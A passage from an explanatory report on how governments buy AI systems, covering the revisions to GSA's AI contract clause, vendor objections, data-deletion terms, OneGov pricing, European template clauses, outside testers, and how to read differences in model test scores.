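| Government testing | The vendor must provide tools for running the government's own tests on the live system | The vendor must make "best efforts" to provide them |
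| Replacing a model | "Reasonable effort" to give access to the old and new models together, for 30 days with a major version and 15 with a minor one | The same, with looser duties where another company retires the model |
| A change that makes the system less safe or less truthful | Notice within seven days of identifying the change | The same |
| Suspension | The government may suspend use until the vendor fixes performance problems | The government may suspend use at any time |
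| Record of the system's steps | A required minimum, including reasons for choosing a model and links to sources | A summary of the steps that the system performs and records |
| Cost of removing the system after termination for cause | Reasonable costs, if the vendor broke rules on political neutrality | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

The vendors gained most on the parts of the draft that made them responsible for other parties' models. In Will (2026), *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, Palantir calls it "a fundamentally flawed and irrational assumption" that a company offering a platform should be responsible for models it doesn't control. Palantir wanted GSA to withdraw the rule. Nvidia objected that the duties would extend to publishers of open models, who never see government data and have no relationship with the government, and would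 in effect shut them out.

GSA partly addressed this complaint. The duties now apply only to subcontractors that handle government data. If a third party retires the underlying model, the contractor has five business days to pass on the notice and must then make best efforts to provide the replacement. Even a buyer of GSA's size can't get a contractor to promise something it has no power to deliver, and a city buying from a small chatbot firm faces the same difficulty.

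Some of what disappeared would not have protected the public. The March draft came out days after the Pentagon formally blacklisted Anthropic, and would have given every agency a licence like the one the Pentagon had wanted, for "any lawful Government purpose". It would also have barred systems from refusing requests because of the vendor's discretionary policies. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June draft pulled back from this licence. The June draft also added protection for trade secrets and gave vendors a chance to fix problems before the government could terminate a contract for cause.

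The final clause also has less political wording than the March draft. An executive order requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles", and the draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideological dogma that a system must not favour. The final clause asks instead for reasonable efforts to make the model accurate and objective. But the government can still test for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said in *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) that she didn't know exactly what that meant. The right to test would let an agency measure how often a model invents answers or pressure a vendor over its politics, depending on who chooses the questions.

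#### Data terms, and where one of them came from

The March draft gave the government ownership of everything its staff put into a system and everything the system produced. It barred vendors from using this material to train models, sell advertising or guide their own business decisions. Vendors' employees could look at it only when strictly necessary, and had to record each viewing in a log the government could see.

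The final clause defines what is sensitive more precisely. It protects "government usage context", meaning records that reveal how the government works or support a material inference about its non-public activities. For instance, a sudden rise in questions about one country's ports might reveal a plan even if no single question did. The definition closely resembles a test that Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, proposed at a public session in July.

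GSA borrowed an expert too, and only had to hold a consultation to do it. It could do this because its contracts matter to hundreds of companies and scholars. A small hospital that published its draft contract and invited comments would probably receive few or none. GSA also needed its own staff to recognise which suggestions were useful.

When a contract ends, the vendor must delete government data, including fine-tuned models and embeddings, and document the deletion in writing. Embeddings are the numerical versions of documents that AI search tools use. A buyer without technical staff would probably have asked for its files back and forgotten the models and embeddings.

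#### What GSA's leverage can and can't do

JD Supra's *GSA's New Proposed "American AI" Clause for Schedule Contracts* described the March draft as a departure from about a decade in which GSA had tried to match commercial software terms. The agency evidently had leverage that it had chosen not to use. Its engineers had not improved much over the winter, but GSA had decided to make demands, so authority and policy explain the clause better than expertise does.

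This leverage has limits. Some companies warned that they might look for government business outside GSA's contracts. The March draft also let an agency and a vendor rewrite the terms on data, privacy, portability and model changes for a particular order. An expert agency could use that freedom to get better terms, while an agency that didn't understand the original terms might trade them away for a discount.

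### Prices negotiated centrally

GSA also negotiates discounts with technology companies for all federal agencies, through a programme called OneGov. Small agencies gain most, since they could never get such prices alone. But the discounts are temporary. In September 2026 OpenAI moved from a flat fee to charging for use, and the deals with Anthropic and Google were due to expire at the end of that month (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). Most suppliers in the programme are large, but GSA has since made its first direct agreement with a small business, whose discounts on licences and pilots last until September 2028 (Konkel, 2026, *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*).

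The switch to usage pricing puts more of the work on the buyer. An agency that pays a flat fee knows its bill in advance, but one that pays for use has to predict how many requests its staff will send, how long the answers will be and which jobs need the expensive model. At invented prices of 5 cents a request for a strong model and half a cent for a weaker one, an agency that sends a million requests a month would pay $50,000 or $5,000. To find out whether the weaker model is good enough, the agency would have to test that model on its own work.

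A low price can also reduce an agency's leverage later, because staff who have built their routines around a cheap chatbot are harder to switch to another product when the discount ends. OneGov therefore helps an agency buy, but provides neither oversight terms nor people to use them. The terms have to come from GSA's separate AI clause.

### European templates

Amsterdam took a different approach several years before GSA. The city wrote standard terms for buying algorithmic systems that distinguished between the information a supplier must give officials so they can explain a decision to a resident and the more detailed technical information an auditor needs. A supplier that wouldn't publish its code could still agree to provide the explanatory information and limit who saw the technical details. The European Commission's model clauses for AI grew out of Amsterdam's terms.

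Both are free to copy and contain well-drafted questions that most cities would not have thought to ask, but neither gives a city leverage over vendors. GSA's contracting officers have to use its clause, whereas a Dutch or Spanish town that adopts the European template still has to persuade each vendor to sign it. There is little public evidence of how often buyers use the European clauses or how many changes vendors demand, so we can't say whether the clauses improve the final contracts.

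The templates also differ in how much they leave blank. GSA's clause has fixed periods, such as 30 days to test a new model, that an agency can apply without making any decisions. The Commission's template leaves the required accuracy for the buyer to fill in, and GSA's clause doesn't set an accuracy figure either. A central office couldn't easily set one, because the right figure for a library's chatbot would be wrong for a benefits system.

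### Outsiders who test

A clause can be copied for nothing, whereas a test usually costs money. Several kinds of outsider could run one.

Universities can be a good source of outside experts, as they were for Allegheny County's child welfare model. But the county also had analytics staff who could say what they wanted and act on the findings, so borrowing experts may work best for institutions that already have a few of their own.

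Consultants are easier to hire than professors, and they can work to a buyer's deadline. But a consultant who also works for vendors has a reason to go easy on them, and one who leaves when the contract ends takes the knowledge with them, leaving the buyer no better prepared for the renewal. The British nuclear regulator's "embedded contractor", who works under the client's own arrangements, avoids some of these problems. For AI purchases, several small hospitals might share a part-time tester in this role.

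Certification would be cheaper still, since one test would serve every buyer. Agencies already rely on certificates for security, such as SOC 2 reports, in which an auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. Kuehnert and colleagues found no comparable scheme for a model's behaviour, bias or suitability for a particular job. They advise the GovAI Coalition not to base its own quality certificate on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments also share how products performed.

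Even a good certificate would cover only part of what a buyer needs to know. An outside laboratory could establish once for all buyers whether a chatbot handles Spanish as well as English, but it could not tell a hospital what threshold to set for its sepsis alert, because that depends on the hospital's own patients.

The tester's independence matters too. Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, a blog post on what private firms can learn from GSA's clause, advises buyers to keep control of their test cases and of the method for judging the answers. OpenAI had scheduled its testing service, Evals, to shut down on 30 November 2026, the day Anthropic was due to retire one of its Claude models. A company using Evals to choose a replacement for that model would have had to rebuild its tests as the deadline approached.

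### AI as the outside expert

A language model might seem the obvious substitute for in-house experts, since it costs little and avoids the problem of staff leaving for better jobs. It could plausibly help a town clerk compare a vendor's contract with GSA's clause and list what is missing. It could also draft test questions in several languages, or sort a thousand answers into likely right and likely wrong for a person to check.

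Companies already sell AI tools for evaluating proposals. Two of the nine vendor employees whom Kuehnert and colleagues interviewed worked on such tools. Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026) reports that no federal acquisition rule yet governs how agencies may use AI to judge bids.

We lack evidence that buyers who use these tools get better terms or catch more faults, and there are reasons to doubt that the tools can do the harder parts of the job. A vendor can write its bid to get a good rating from the software that will read it. A model may also share blind spots with the product it is judging, especially if the same company made both. And when a tool reports an accuracy of 87%, the buyer, like Jennifer with her R-squared, has to decide whether that is good enough. Current models could offer a well-argued opinion on that, but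 somebody at the city still has to be answerable for accepting it.

### Does a borrowed clause work when nobody can check it?

Some of GSA's terms work almost by themselves, while others do nothing until a person with some skill acts on them:

| Term in GSA's clause | What the buyer has to do |
|---|---|
| Precedence over the vendor's own terms | Nothing, unless there is a dispute, when it needs a lawyer |
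| Deletion of data at the end | Check that the vendor's record covers fine-tuned models and embeddings as well as files |
| Notice of a harmful change | Read the notice and decide whether to stop using the system |
| Access to the old and new models together | Run the same tests on both before the old one goes |
| The right to run its own benchmarks | Write the benchmarks |
| A summary of what an AI agent did | Retrieve it, read it and notice what is missing |

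The terms at the top mostly concern data, and a buyer with competent lawyers benefits considerably from them. The terms further down concern safety and oversight and depend on the buyer's technical staff. Zava calls an evaluation window "just a countdown" if the buyer has no tests of its own.

Writing the tests isn't enough either, because someone has to interpret the results. Suppose an agency puts 100 questions to each model. The old one gets 90 right and the new one gets 85. Whether the new model is really worse depends on how much such scores vary by luck. For two scores p₁ and p₂, each from n questions, the typical chance variation in the difference is

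√(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n).

With 100 questions, this comes to about 4.7 percentage points, so a five-point drop could easily be due to chance. With 1,000 questions it falls to about 1.5 points, and the same drop would be strong evidence that the new model is worse. Asking both models the same questions and looking at where their results differ would give a more precise comparison. An official who doesn't know this might reject a sound replacement, or approve a bad one after trying a dozen questions.

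The notice of harmful changes is also weak because the seven days run from when the contractor identifies the change, so a contractor that doesn't look for such changes has nothing to report. A buyer that relies on the notice alone could miss a problem for as long as Mountain View's police did.

A shared clause does have one advantage over a clause that a single buyer negotiates, because one agency's discovery can protect the others. Consider again the vendor that gains by skipping its tests whenever the chance of discovery is below one in four. Suppose 50 agencies use the same product under the same clause, and each has only a 1% chance of noticing. If their chances are independent, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The vendor would then do better to run the tests, if a single discovery brings the whole penalty.

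That calculation depends on agencies telling each other what they find. The White House's rules protect their right to share a vendor's test results, but the agencies that GAO audited had no systematic records of lessons to share. Pooling also works only for faults that affect every customer, such as a weaker model or a skipped test. It would not catch a setting that exposes one city's data, or a model that fails on one hospital's patients. For those, a buyer needs someone who can examine its own system, whether on staff, shared with another institution or hired temporarily.
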